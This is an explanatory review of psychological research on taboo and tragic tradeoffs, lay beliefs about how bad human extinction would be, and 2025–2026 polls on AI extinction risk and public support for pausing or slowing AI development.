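People also object to such markets for reasons other than the mixing of relationships. Fiske and Tetlock describe a conference paper by Lerner, Newman and Tetlock, who suspected that liberals dislike markets in organs and adoption because poor people might be driven to sell. Telling people that everyone involved was reasonably well off reduced their outrage, but only a little. The researchers also found some support for the idea that people fear setting a precedent.

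People can be outraged even when no one proposes a trade. In later experiments, Tetlock and colleagues found that people committed to racial equality were the angriest at anyone who used statistics about race to judge individual cases. Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject what-if stories that applied everyday causes to events in the Bible, and some tried to cleanse themselves after merely considering them. Putting a price on a relationship therefore seems to be one of several ways to provoke the same reaction.

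### The administrator who thinks too long

The hospital experiment tested whether people treat thinking about a taboo tradeoff as an offence in itself. Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people the story of the hospital administrator and the liver transplant. In the taboo version, the administrator weighs a five-year-old boy's life against the million dollars. In the tragic version, he weighs it against another boy's life. Each person read one of the versions.

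The researchers also varied how Robert decided and what he chose. Some people read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and needed "much time, thought, and contemplation". He then either saved Johnny or did not. That made eight versions, and each person read one.

The table gives the average outrage at Robert, from 1 to 7, whatever he finally chose.

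| Robert's choice | Easy and quick | Difficult and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Taking a long time to decide made Robert look worse when money was at stake but better when he had to choose between two children, and it hardly mattered which boy he saved. The result for the taboo choice involving money is surprising, because people would presumably want an official to think carefully before making a million-dollar decision.

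Robert's final choice did matter in the taboo version. Outrage averaged 5.41 if he kept the money and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. It was lowest of all (1.51) when he saved Johnny quickly, but about 3.4 when he did so after long thought, even though most people consider saving Johnny the right thing to do. This difference is the best evidence that people object to the weighing as well as to the outcome. But 3.4 is still below the middle of the scale, so "outrage" is a strong word for their reaction when he deliberated before saving Johnny.

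People also said whether Robert should lose his job or be punished, and whether they would end a friendship with him. They were most punitive when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. Fiske and Tetlock point out that an official who has to make such a choice therefore has a motive to hide it, delay it or leave it to somebody else.

Cleansing followed a similar pattern. The researchers asked people whether they would give time to a campaign for organ donation, and willingness averaged 4.88 after the taboo version and 4.06 after the tragic one. Within the taboo version, it was 5.33 if Robert had hesitated and 4.46 if he had not. Tetlock and colleagues allow that people may have concluded from the story that hospitals need more resources for the desperately ill. But both versions mention the shortage of donors, and Robert's hesitation doesn't worsen it, so a practical wish to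 help can't easily account for the differences.

A weakness of the experiment is that Robert was always either quick and sure or slow and torn. An administrator who knew at once that he would save Johnny but spent a month checking the accounts might not offend anybody. People may have been judging what Robert's doubts revealed about him, much as they would judge a swimmer who stopped to think before rescuing a drowning child. Fiske and Tetlock would probably agree, since they think anyone who seriously considers such a price shows himself unfit for his role.

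### Why the choice itself feels easy

Observers may be furious about a taboo tradeoff, but the person who has to make the choice often finds it simple. Hanselmann and Tanner asked Swiss students to imagine being the decision-maker. In one taboo scenario, the student led the local authority of a village after a severe flood and chose between better flood protection and a more attractive village square. In one of the tragic scenarios, the student ran a global company that could only afford to improve either workplace safety or environmental protection. The routine scenario was a choice between job offers.

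The first experiment had 83 usable questionnaires. The second used 223 completed scenarios from a group of 130 students. It had a better measure of difficulty and included a routine scenario that few students associated with protected values. The table shows the average ratings. Students rated difficulty from 1 to 7 in both experiments, but rated negative emotions from 1 to 7 in the first and from 1 to 5 in the second.

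| Tradeoff | Difficulty, first | Difficulty, second | Negative emotions, first | Negative emotions, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2.89 | 3.77 | 2.90 | 1.86 |
| Taboo | 2.34 | 3.11 | 3.28 | 2.07 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 2.74 |

Taboo choices were the easiest in both experiments, and tragic choices were the hardest. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a protected value acts as a shortcut, which settles the choice when only one option involves something a person will not give up but fails when both do.

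The evidence that taboo choices are distressing is weaker. In the second experiment, the difference between taboo and routine choices could have been due to chance. In the first, the difference came entirely from the workplace safety scenario, which scored 3.98. Students found the flood scenario less upsetting (2.58) than choosing a job. Deciding that flood defences matter more than a prettier square may be less upsetting than reading about a man who might let a child die to save money.

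That example also suggests a simpler reason why the taboo choices were easy. Almost anyone would put flood protection first in a village that had just flooded, whether or not they held a protected value. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a taboo choice with a very attractive ordinary good, such as a new school for the village.

In the first experiment in *What's bad is easy*, 248 people each read 11 of 22 short proposals and said how far they agreed with various reasons for rejecting them. Some reasons were emotional, such as "This proposal makes me angry", while others concerned how hard the proposal was to judge. People disapproved most of a car company's decision not to recall a defective model because repairs would cost too much for the few lives they would save. They disapproved least of a plan to grow artificial skin for burn patients.

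The best and worst proposals were the easiest to think about. Among the 13 proposals with above-average disapproval, those people disliked more were easier to judge (a correlation of −0.80 between disapproval and difficulty). Among the other nine, those people disliked more were harder to judge (0.82). Lichtenstein and her co-authors think that people recognise a very bad proposal at once and see no need to study the details. Another possibility is that thinking hard about a proposal makes it seem less awful.

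Researchers tried to find out by interfering with people's thinking. In the Texas experiment, some students had to remember a seven-digit number while they read, and some received the sentences in scrambled order. Neither had much effect on their disapproval. In another experiment, with 274 people, the researchers told half to think hard about each proposal and the other half to let their feelings flow, and again found almost no difference. Many of those told to think hard wrote down emotional reactions, some quite vulgar.

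The researchers favour the explanation that bad proposals are easy to recognise, but concede that they haven't ruled out the alternative. Their attempts to change how people thought mostly failed. For instance, scrambling the sentences made only one of the three proposals seem harder. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if such an attempt succeeded.

They also hoped to distinguish a taboo from ordinary strong disapproval, but could not. The proposals ranked in nearly the same order on all six measures of disapproval. Even among people who demanded absurd sums of money, those who asked for a million dollars tended to disapprove more than those who asked for a hundred thousand. A quick, easy "no at any odds" therefore doesn't show whether someone holds a protected value or just dislikes the proposal very strongly.

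### When money makes a deal worse

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues studied responses to proposed peace deals in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Among people for whom the disputed issue was a protected value, adding money to a deal increased opposition, while a symbolic concession reduced it. If these people had just been comparing gains with losses, the added money could not have made the deal less attractive.

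Fiske and Tetlock's theory accounts for both results. Money turns the deal into a sale of something that people believe is not for sale. With a symbolic concession, the other side acknowledges that the thing matters and that giving it up is a sacrifice. People might also take the money as a sign that the terms are bad, reasoning that nobody pays extra for a fair deal. But that distrust doesn't so easily explain why a concession with no material value would help.

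Hanselmann and Tanner point out that Ginges and his co-authors found much stronger emotions than they did. They think their own scenarios may not have been vivid enough. The people in the peace study also had a real stake in the conflict they were asked about, whereas the Swiss students only had to imagine running a village.

By analogy, offering every citizen a yearly payment for accepting some risk of extinction might increase opposition among people who treat human survival as a protected value. The peace study did not test this, and people might see a payment from a technology's profits as a fair share instead of a bribe.

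### Changing the description

One could easily redescribe Robert's taboo tradeoff as a tragic one, and Tetlock reports that such redescription often leads people to accept a tradeoff. Part of the million dollars would go towards better equipment, which can save patients. If the story had described those patients, Robert would have been choosing between Johnny and other sick people, and thinking for a long time might have counted in his favour.

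In a similar example, Fiske and Tetlock suggest that a committee worried about the shortage of organs could ban their sale but allow a financial reward for community spirit, or compensation for the donor's sacrifice. The same money might then change hands, but as thanks for a gift. This is a policy suggestion that they did not test.

Something similar may happen to people making decisions in war. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) argues that a taboo on a weapon can stop restraining an individual when it conflicts with another norm, and uses the American general George Marshall as a case. A commander who would never use a forbidden weapon for convenience might consider it if he thought he also had a duty to use it.

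The same reasoning applies to a gamble on artificial intelligence. What follows is an inference from the research above and not a finding about AI. Consider two ways of describing one technology:

- AI would bring great prosperity, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction.
- AI would save millions of people from dying of disease, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction.

Both descriptions could be true at once, since a richer world can afford more medicine and medical research might make the world richer. But the first is a taboo tradeoff, so more people would probably refuse at once and resent the question. The second is closer to a tragic tradeoff, so people would probably find it harder and more upsetting, and more of them might accept. A government that spent a year on the decision would probably look callous under the first description and responsible under the second.

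Baron and Leshner's wheat questionnaire offers some indirect support, since protected values were less common when the benefit was food for the hungry than when it was cheaper farming.

The second description may not work as well as a typical tragic tradeoff, for two reasons. Robert had to choose between two boys, but here the patients who stand to gain are also among the people who would die. Some respondents may therefore see no real conflict between saving some people and keeping everyone alive, and refuse just as quickly as before. Opponents could also turn the tragic tradeoff back into a taboo one by saying that companies want to risk everyone's life to sell medicines.

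Higher acceptance of the medical version wouldn't confirm the inference either, because people may think that saving millions of lives is a larger benefit than prosperity. A survey could address this by first asking people how much they value each benefit when it carries no risk, then comparing only benefits they value equally. It should also ask how difficult the choice was and whether the question made them angry. If people were angry about the offer of prosperity but only torn over the offer of cures, the kind of benefit would matter as well as its size.

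## How bad do people think human extinction would be, and how much priority does preventing it get?

Refusing to risk human extinction for cures or prosperity makes most sense if people think extinction would be very bad. Most people say it would be bad, though the majority is smaller than one might guess. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, also let people answer "neither good nor bad". In three surveys in the United States and China, 66% to 70% of people said extinction within about a century would be bad, 21% to 27% chose the neutral answer, and 7% to 9% said it would be good.

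Someone who is neutral about extinction can still refuse the 1 in 1,000 gamble, because it might kill eight billion people who want to live. People might therefore refuse in order to protect those alive now, the continuation of humanity, or both. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit helps separate these two motives.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best of these and extinction the worst, but Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and extinction. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million, so anyone who counts only deaths will say the first is greater. Parfit thought the second was greater, because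 the survivors of a 99% war could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert and his co-authors put a version of this question to British and American adults and to Oxford students, and report a total of 2,507 participants. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. The lower toll should have made it easier to agree with Parfit, since the first difference then involves only four times as many deaths as the second, instead of 99 times as many.

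Some people read the plain question and others read one of four variations. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children. The third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. In the fourth, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it died out.

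The table gives the percentage who found extinction "uniquely bad", meaning that they thought the second difference was greater.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

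These percentages exclude anyone who did not rank "no catastrophe" best and extinction worst, which was 17% of the British people who got the plain question and 34% of the students. Some of them may think a ruined world with a fifth of its people left would be worse than extinction.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims and overlook the long run. More people agreed with Parfit in the zebra and sterility versions, which were meant to make people dwell less on the victims, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. The reminder also roughly doubled the share who agreed with him. Some people may have agreed out of politeness, since the reminder showed what the researchers considered important. About half of the British people who read it, and three fifths of the Americans, still thought the first difference was greater.

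These people may disagree with Parfit without having overlooked anything. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, list several arguments against his view. One is that the future might contain so much suffering that it would be better if it never happened. Another is that bringing new people into existence may be morally neutral, in which case extinction is bad only for those it kills. Schubert and Caviola cite evidence that people on average think adding happy people makes the world better, and infer that most do not hold the neutral view. But when Schubert's 183 Americans answered a similar question, they averaged 4.45 out of 7, barely above the midpoint.

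People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether someone resists giving the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is some evidence that reflection leads people towards Parfit's view, but people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many ways. The researchers also surveyed a small group of 28 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction the most important cause, recruited partly through a newsletter on effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good). In this group, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even with the plain question.

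If most people think extinction is terrible chiefly because of the deaths, those who refuse to risk it at any odds may be protecting human life rather than the survival of humanity. They would then refuse a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 80% of humanity just as firmly. Some evidence suggests that people also care about humanity continuing. In a poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman and his colleagues report that people preferred a long future with few people alive at any time, such as a million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter one.

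### How likely extinction is, and how likely it would have to be

Coleman and colleagues wanted to know why societies do not give more priority to preventing extinction. In their first study, they asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to die out in the next 100 years, and the median answer was 5%. They also asked what chance of extinction this century would justify making its prevention "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median answer to this question, which they call the required likelihood, was 30%. For 71% of the Americans, the required likelihood was higher than their own estimate, which implies that they did not think extinction was likely enough to be the highest priority.

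The table gives the medians from all five studies, which had 2,147 participants between them.

| Study | Participants | Estimated likelihood | Required likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (US, July 2022) | 185 | 5% | 30% |
| 1b (China, February 2023) | 143 | 15% | 40% |
| 2 (US, March 2024) | 251 | 5% | – |
| 3 (US, January 2023) | 1,000 | – | 20%, or 9.5% after a question about a city |
| 4 (US, March 2023) | 568 | 12%, or 5% after training | 22%, or 20% after training |

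The 5% is close to the median of 6% that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, but the 5% figure is unreliable. The average in the first study was 20%, so some people gave very high figures, and the untrained group in Study 4 had a median of 12%. According to the post *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, Spencer Greenberg ran several online surveys in 2017 and got medians between 0.00001% and 1% for the next 50 years. The lowest is half a million times smaller than 5%, far too large a difference to be explained by halving the period. People probably have no settled number in mind and give one that seems reasonable for the question they are asked.

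The required likelihood varied less, from 20% to 40% among people who had received no special treatment. But "very highest priority" is a demanding phrase, and people are reluctant to put one good cause above all others even when extinction isn't involved. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* describes a study in which 44% of participants wanted to split $100 between two charities after learning that one was 100 times more effective than the other. Some of the 30% may reflect that reluctance rather than people placing a low value on human survival.

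Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, reasoning that collectivist societies may worry less about technology and tend to be more optimistic about the future. The Chinese median was three times the American one, but neither this difference nor the difference in required likelihood was statistically significant. About the same share in each country called extinction bad (70% in China and 69% in the United States), and 64% of Chinese participants had a required likelihood above their own estimate.

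This is weak evidence that the two countries agree. The researchers recruited only 202 people in China and excluded 59 of them for failing an attention check. They also asked the Chinese participants about "this century" but the Americans about the next 100 years, and they asked only the Americans about spending.

### One priority among several

The Americans in the first study wanted far more spent on preventing extinction. Their median guess was that the world spends 2% of its income on this, and their median answer for how much it should spend was 11%. Sixty-three percent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society.

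That last answer conflicts with the required likelihoods. 63% agreed that prevention should come first, and 71% of the same people gave figures that imply it should not, so at least a third did both. It is easy to agree with a statement about human extinction when it mentions no other cause. Schubert's 183 Americans also leaned towards rating funding for this work as more important than funding for areas such as education and health care (5.43 out of 7), when they compared it with all of these areas at once.

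In Study 2, Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues from most to least important for society, and extinction came sixth.

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
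| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.67 |

However, people were split on where to rank extinction. The standard deviation of its rankings was 2.73, the largest for any issue. If people had placed it in each of the eight positions equally often, the standard deviation would have been about 2.3, so the answers must have bunched towards both ends of the list, evidently with more people at or near the bottom than the top. "One important issue among several" therefore describes the sample as a whole better than the individuals in it. Those who ranked extinction at or near the top might include most of the people who would say "no at any odds", but the study did not ask about that.

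### Two attempts to change people's minds

Coleman and colleagues next tried to raise the priority people give to preventing extinction by changing how they reason about it. In Study 3, half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely it would have to be before reducing it should be the top priority. Then they answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The researchers expected the comparison to make people notice how much more is at stake with extinction.

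The city question lowered the median required likelihood for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it hardly changed people's priorities. When they chose between preventing extinction and five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the average was 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers infer that people do not set priorities by checking whether a risk has passed some threshold. Alternatively, the city question may not have changed anyone's view. Someone who has just written 10% for a city may realise that the figure for the whole world should be lower and write 5% to be consistent, without caring more about extinction.

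In Study 4, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning about expected value, which means multiplying how likely an event is by how good or bad it would be. They practised on examples such as a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, and 85% got at least two of the three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use this reasoning in the rest of the survey. Their priorities were almost identical to those of people who had no training (−0.69 against −0.68), and so were their required likelihoods. But the training lowered their estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, perhaps because the lesson focused on unlikely disasters. As a result, the share of people whose required likelihood was above their estimate rose from 61% to 77%.

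Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. The untreated group in Study 3 leaned towards preventing extinction (0.54), while the untreated group in Study 4 leaned the other way (−0.68). Both groups were American and used the same scale, and the gap between them is about twelve times the effect of the city question. Although arguments may have had little effect on people's priorities, something about the questionnaire seems to have had a large one, possibly the order of the questions. In Study 3, people had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, and they gave their own estimate of the danger only at the end. In Study 4, they gave it at the start.

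### Would a person with an absolute value answer like this?

Someone who gave human survival absolute priority would put preventing extinction first at any likelihood above zero, as long as more effort could reduce the risk. In the first study, 92% of the Americans thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly. But the median respondent required a 30% likelihood of extinction before putting prevention first, and even those who wanted spending to rise more than fivefold left about nine tenths of the world's income for other things. Most of these respondents therefore do not treat human survival as outweighing every other good.

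The issues that extinction was compared with may be part of the explanation. Healthcare and poverty relief also save lives, so a person who treats both life and human survival as protected values faces a tragic tradeoff when ranking these issues against extinction, and could put healthcare first without abandoning either value.

A more general reply is that people may hold an absolute prohibition on causing extinction but only a limited duty to prevent it. This draws on Baron and Spranca's idea that protected values are rules about action. People can obey any number of prohibitions at once by not acting, but they have to divide their time and money among duties to help. An absolute ban on gambling with extinction means giving up only the gains from the gamble, although those could be enormous if the gamble is for cures.

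Nothing in Coleman's results counts against this reply, since the studies asked only about preventing extinction and never about causing it. A little algebra shows how much work the reply has to do. Suppose a person refuses cures for most diseases at a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction. If this person weighs outcomes by their probability, extinction is at least 999 times as bad as the cures are good. Suppose the same person would choose a prevention programme over those cures only if extinction were at least 30% likely. Let *f* be the fraction of the risk that the programme would remove, with *L* for the loss from extinction and *B* for the gain from the cures, as before. At 30%, the two options are roughly equal in value:

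*f* × 0.3 × *L* = *B*.

Since *L*/*B* is at least 999, *f* is at most about 1 in 300. So if this person is weighing costs and benefits in both cases, they must think the programme would do almost nothing. Some people may think so. Coleman and colleagues concede that a person can believe the risk is reducible and still expect any actual programme to make only a marginal difference. If someone expects more from prevention, something else must explain their two answers, such as a rule against causing the risk.

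The rule has an odd consequence, however. If an asteroid had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity, and deflecting it would use up the money for the cures, a person with only a limited duty to prevent extinction might keep the cures and accept the risk. They would end up with the cures and an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, which is the outcome they refused when the cures themselves created the risk. This is inconsistent if only outcomes matter, but not if it also matters who creates a risk, and the example doesn't settle which view is right.

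The reply fits less well with what people say about their duties. The 183 Americans in Schubert's study felt strongly that human extinction needs to be prevented (6.01 out of 7) and that they had a moral obligation to prevent it (5.69). Most of Lim and Baron's absolute opponents saw a duty to stop the actions they opposed, so a person who forbids causing extinction should want to stop others from causing it too. In two of Coleman's studies, the examples of extinction risks were nuclear war, an asteroid, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic. People create three of those four dangers, so much of the risk participants had in mind would come from human action. If the prohibition were widespread, one would expect stopping such dangers to rank higher than sixth out of eight, unless people find it hard to think of "human extinction" as something anyone does.

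There is some evidence that people's support for preventing extinction depends on what they think would cause it. A University of British Columbia article, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, describes research by Billet and colleagues in which people who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global threats. According to IFLScience, "extreme action" meant spending 10% of American GDP on the risk, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government. This is consistent with people believing that causing extinction is forbidden, but they may also favour action against human causes because they think it would work, whereas little can be done about an act of God.

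Permitting a risk falls somewhere between causing it and failing to prevent it. A government that licenses a dangerous technology lets others build it but doesn't build it itself. If people feel responsible for what others do in their name, as Baron and Spranca's account of protected values suggests, many will probably count the licence as an act and apply the stricter rule for acts.

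## How much extinction risk from AI do people say they would accept for its benefits?

No one seems to have asked a representative sample of any country's people how much extinction risk from AI they would accept for its benefits, so the answer is unknown. Pollsters asked Americans many questions about AI and extinction in the autumn of 2026, but mostly about how likely extinction was, how much it worried them and what AI companies should do. Readers can easily mistake the answers for a measure of how much risk the public would accept.

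### Five questions that sound alike

| Kind of question | Example | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction? | A belief about the future |
| Worry | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | A feeling |
| Policy | Should AI development speed up, carry on, slow down or stop? | A preferred course of action |
| Choice | Would you give up faster progress to get safer AI? | Which of two goods a person would sacrifice |
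| Limit | What is the highest chance of extinction you would accept for AI's benefits? | A personal risk threshold |

Only choice questions and limit questions measure a tradeoff. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. Anna would not accept even a 1 in a million risk, while Ben would accept 5% in exchange for an end to disease. Both would give the same answer to a likelihood question. Suppose Carla and David would each accept a risk of at most 1 in 1,000. Carla believes the real chance is 1 in 10 and wants development to stop, while David believes it is 1 in a million and wants development to continue. They would give opposite answers to a policy question, although they have the same threshold.

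Worry is harder to interpret because it depends on how likely people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, and how much they worry in general.

A question that asks people to choose between two goods can show which one they would give up, but not how much of it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll that asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". In the poll, 86% were in favour and 9% were opposed. This tradeoff is easy for many people, because someone who already wants AI to slow down gives up nothing by supporting standards that slow it down. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

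### Who has asked for a limit?

Surveys of AI researchers have not asked how much extinction risk they would accept. The best-known survey, conducted in 2023, gave each of its 2,778 participants one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was about future AI advances in general, another was about the same advances within the next 100 years, and the third was about humans being unable to control advanced AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer to the general question was 5%, but this doesn't show whether the researchers thought a 5% risk was tolerable.

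*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty and disagreement. In a summer 2024 survey, the team asked researchers which one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Among the 4,260 researchers surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were balanced. These results are compatible with the median of 5%, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation.

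O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of these, 77% put designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The other 23% put AGI first. Members had to choose between the two priorities, but each decided what "acceptable" meant, so someone who would accept a 1 in 10 risk of extinction could give the same answer as someone who would accept none.

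*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model, rather than a survey, to calculate the highest probability of extinction that a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. The result depends on the model's assumptions about what a planner should value, so it doesn't measure what the public would accept.

The same paper notes that the heads of some AI companies have put the chance of doom at about 10–25% while continuing to build AI. Their behaviour doesn't show how much risk they would find acceptable either, because someone who thinks the risk is far too high may still build a technology if they expect others to build it anyway and believe they can build it more safely.

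People have also been asked about acceptable risk for dangers smaller than extinction. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents read about the use of AI for legal tasks, rated how acceptable the risks were and explained how they had weighed them against the benefits. They considered the risks only moderately severe. Baron and Leshner's questionnaire about genetically engineered wheat is closer to asking how much risk people would accept, because it asked whether they would approve at stated odds, but none of its harms was close to human extinction.

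In one informal poll, readers of an online forum for effective altruists chose the lowest probability of doom at which developing AGI would be unacceptable, and the median was 1%. If people weigh outcomes by their probability, a 1% limit implies that they consider doom 99 times as bad as AI's benefits are good. However, no more than about seven people answered this question, and they were self-selected from a group that thinks about extinction far more than most people do. Respondents also disagreed about what "doom" meant. Of the 21 people who answered a question about the mildest outcome that would count, about 80% excluded AI taking control without killing anyone.

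The comments on that poll show a disagreement that the median does not, about whether any limit above zero can be acceptable. One participant set the limit at 80%, partly because an AI that had taken control would probably still help to end poverty and ageing. Another rejected the question, arguing that naming a probability means saying how many people one is willing to kill in expectation.

### The polls of autumn 2026

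The poll that received the most attention surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Public First, a London research firm, conducted it for Politico. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, gives the total as 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

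The pollsters also asked people whether AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% chose the pause, 31% chose continuing, and 22% didn't know. This resembles a choice question because it mentions both risks and benefits. But each option combines a policy with a reason for it, so the question doesn't suit someone who wants a pause to protect jobs, or someone who thinks AI is not yet good enough but still too dangerous to develop.

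Other pollsters offered slowing AI development as an alternative to stopping it, and many people chose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac asked people to pick one of four options for American AI companies. Forty-seven percent said the companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Seventy-three percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

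A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed 2,000 American adults. According to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

| Survey | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September – 5 October 2025 | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% in favour |
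| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Support for a halt ranges from 30% to 64% across the surveys. It was lowest when people could choose a slowdown instead, which suggests that many who choose a halt when that option is missing mainly want more caution. The surveys also differ in date and in how they reached people, so the answer options may not explain the whole gap.

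The Future of Life Institute's survey is the only one of the three known to have offered people the answer "never". For "expert-level" AI, 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and a further 40% wanted development to stop until AI is proven safe and controllable. Some of the 17% may hold a protected value, but the question didn't mention a probability of extinction, and people might say "never" because they worry about jobs or the concentration of power. "Proven safe" is also vague, since some people may take it to mean zero risk and others a risk no greater than that of flying. Someone who would accept a 1 in a million chance of extinction could choose that answer, and so could someone who would accept no risk but believes scientists can eliminate it.

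### What 63% and 48% imply

Politico's figures allow a simple deduction. Suppose everyone who chose a pause also saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Then 48 of the 63 percentage points are accounted for, and the remaining 15% of all respondents saw that risk without choosing a pause. If some of the people who wanted a pause saw less risk than that, the share is higher. It could be as high as 52%, which is everybody who didn't choose a pause. (Sampling error could move these figures by a few points.)

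In another poll, the real figure was higher than such a minimum. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. These figures alone imply that at least 21% thought extinction likely without naming AI as a top issue, but the actual share was 25%.

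The Politico poll doesn't show that at least 15% of Americans accept a moderate risk of extinction. All of the 15% could be among the 22% of respondents who didn't know whether to pause or continue.

Whether anyone who saw at least a moderate risk wanted to continue can't be established from these figures. The 31% who wanted to continue could all be among the 37% who did not see at least a moderate risk. Among Trump voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk, so the 40% who wanted to continue could all be among the remaining 40%. The groups almost certainly overlap, but measuring by how much would require seeing the answers to both questions together.

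Choosing to continue or pause AI development doesn't show how much risk a person would accept for its benefits. Someone who saw the risk and wanted to continue might have had other reasons. They might expect a pause to fail because other countries would carry on, or believe that researchers can make AI safe only by building more of it. Some might want development to slow down and dislike both options. Someone who chose a pause might still accept a 1 in 1,000 risk once the pause ended.

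### Why the figures are so sensitive

People's answers about extinction risk can differ greatly depending on whether they respond in words or numbers. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities used a verbal scale and estimated that 66% of American adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage instead and, from 2,407 responses, estimated that only 13% of adults would say exactly zero (Rethink Priorities, 2023). The median answer was 15%, the average was 26% and the most common was about 1%. The two surveys found almost the same level of worry about AI, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the difference.

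The 15% is hard to reconcile with the median of 5% that Coleman and colleagues twice found for extinction from any cause over a century, because AI can't be more likely to end humanity than all causes together. Different people answered the two surveys, but the gap is another sign that most people don't have a settled number in mind.

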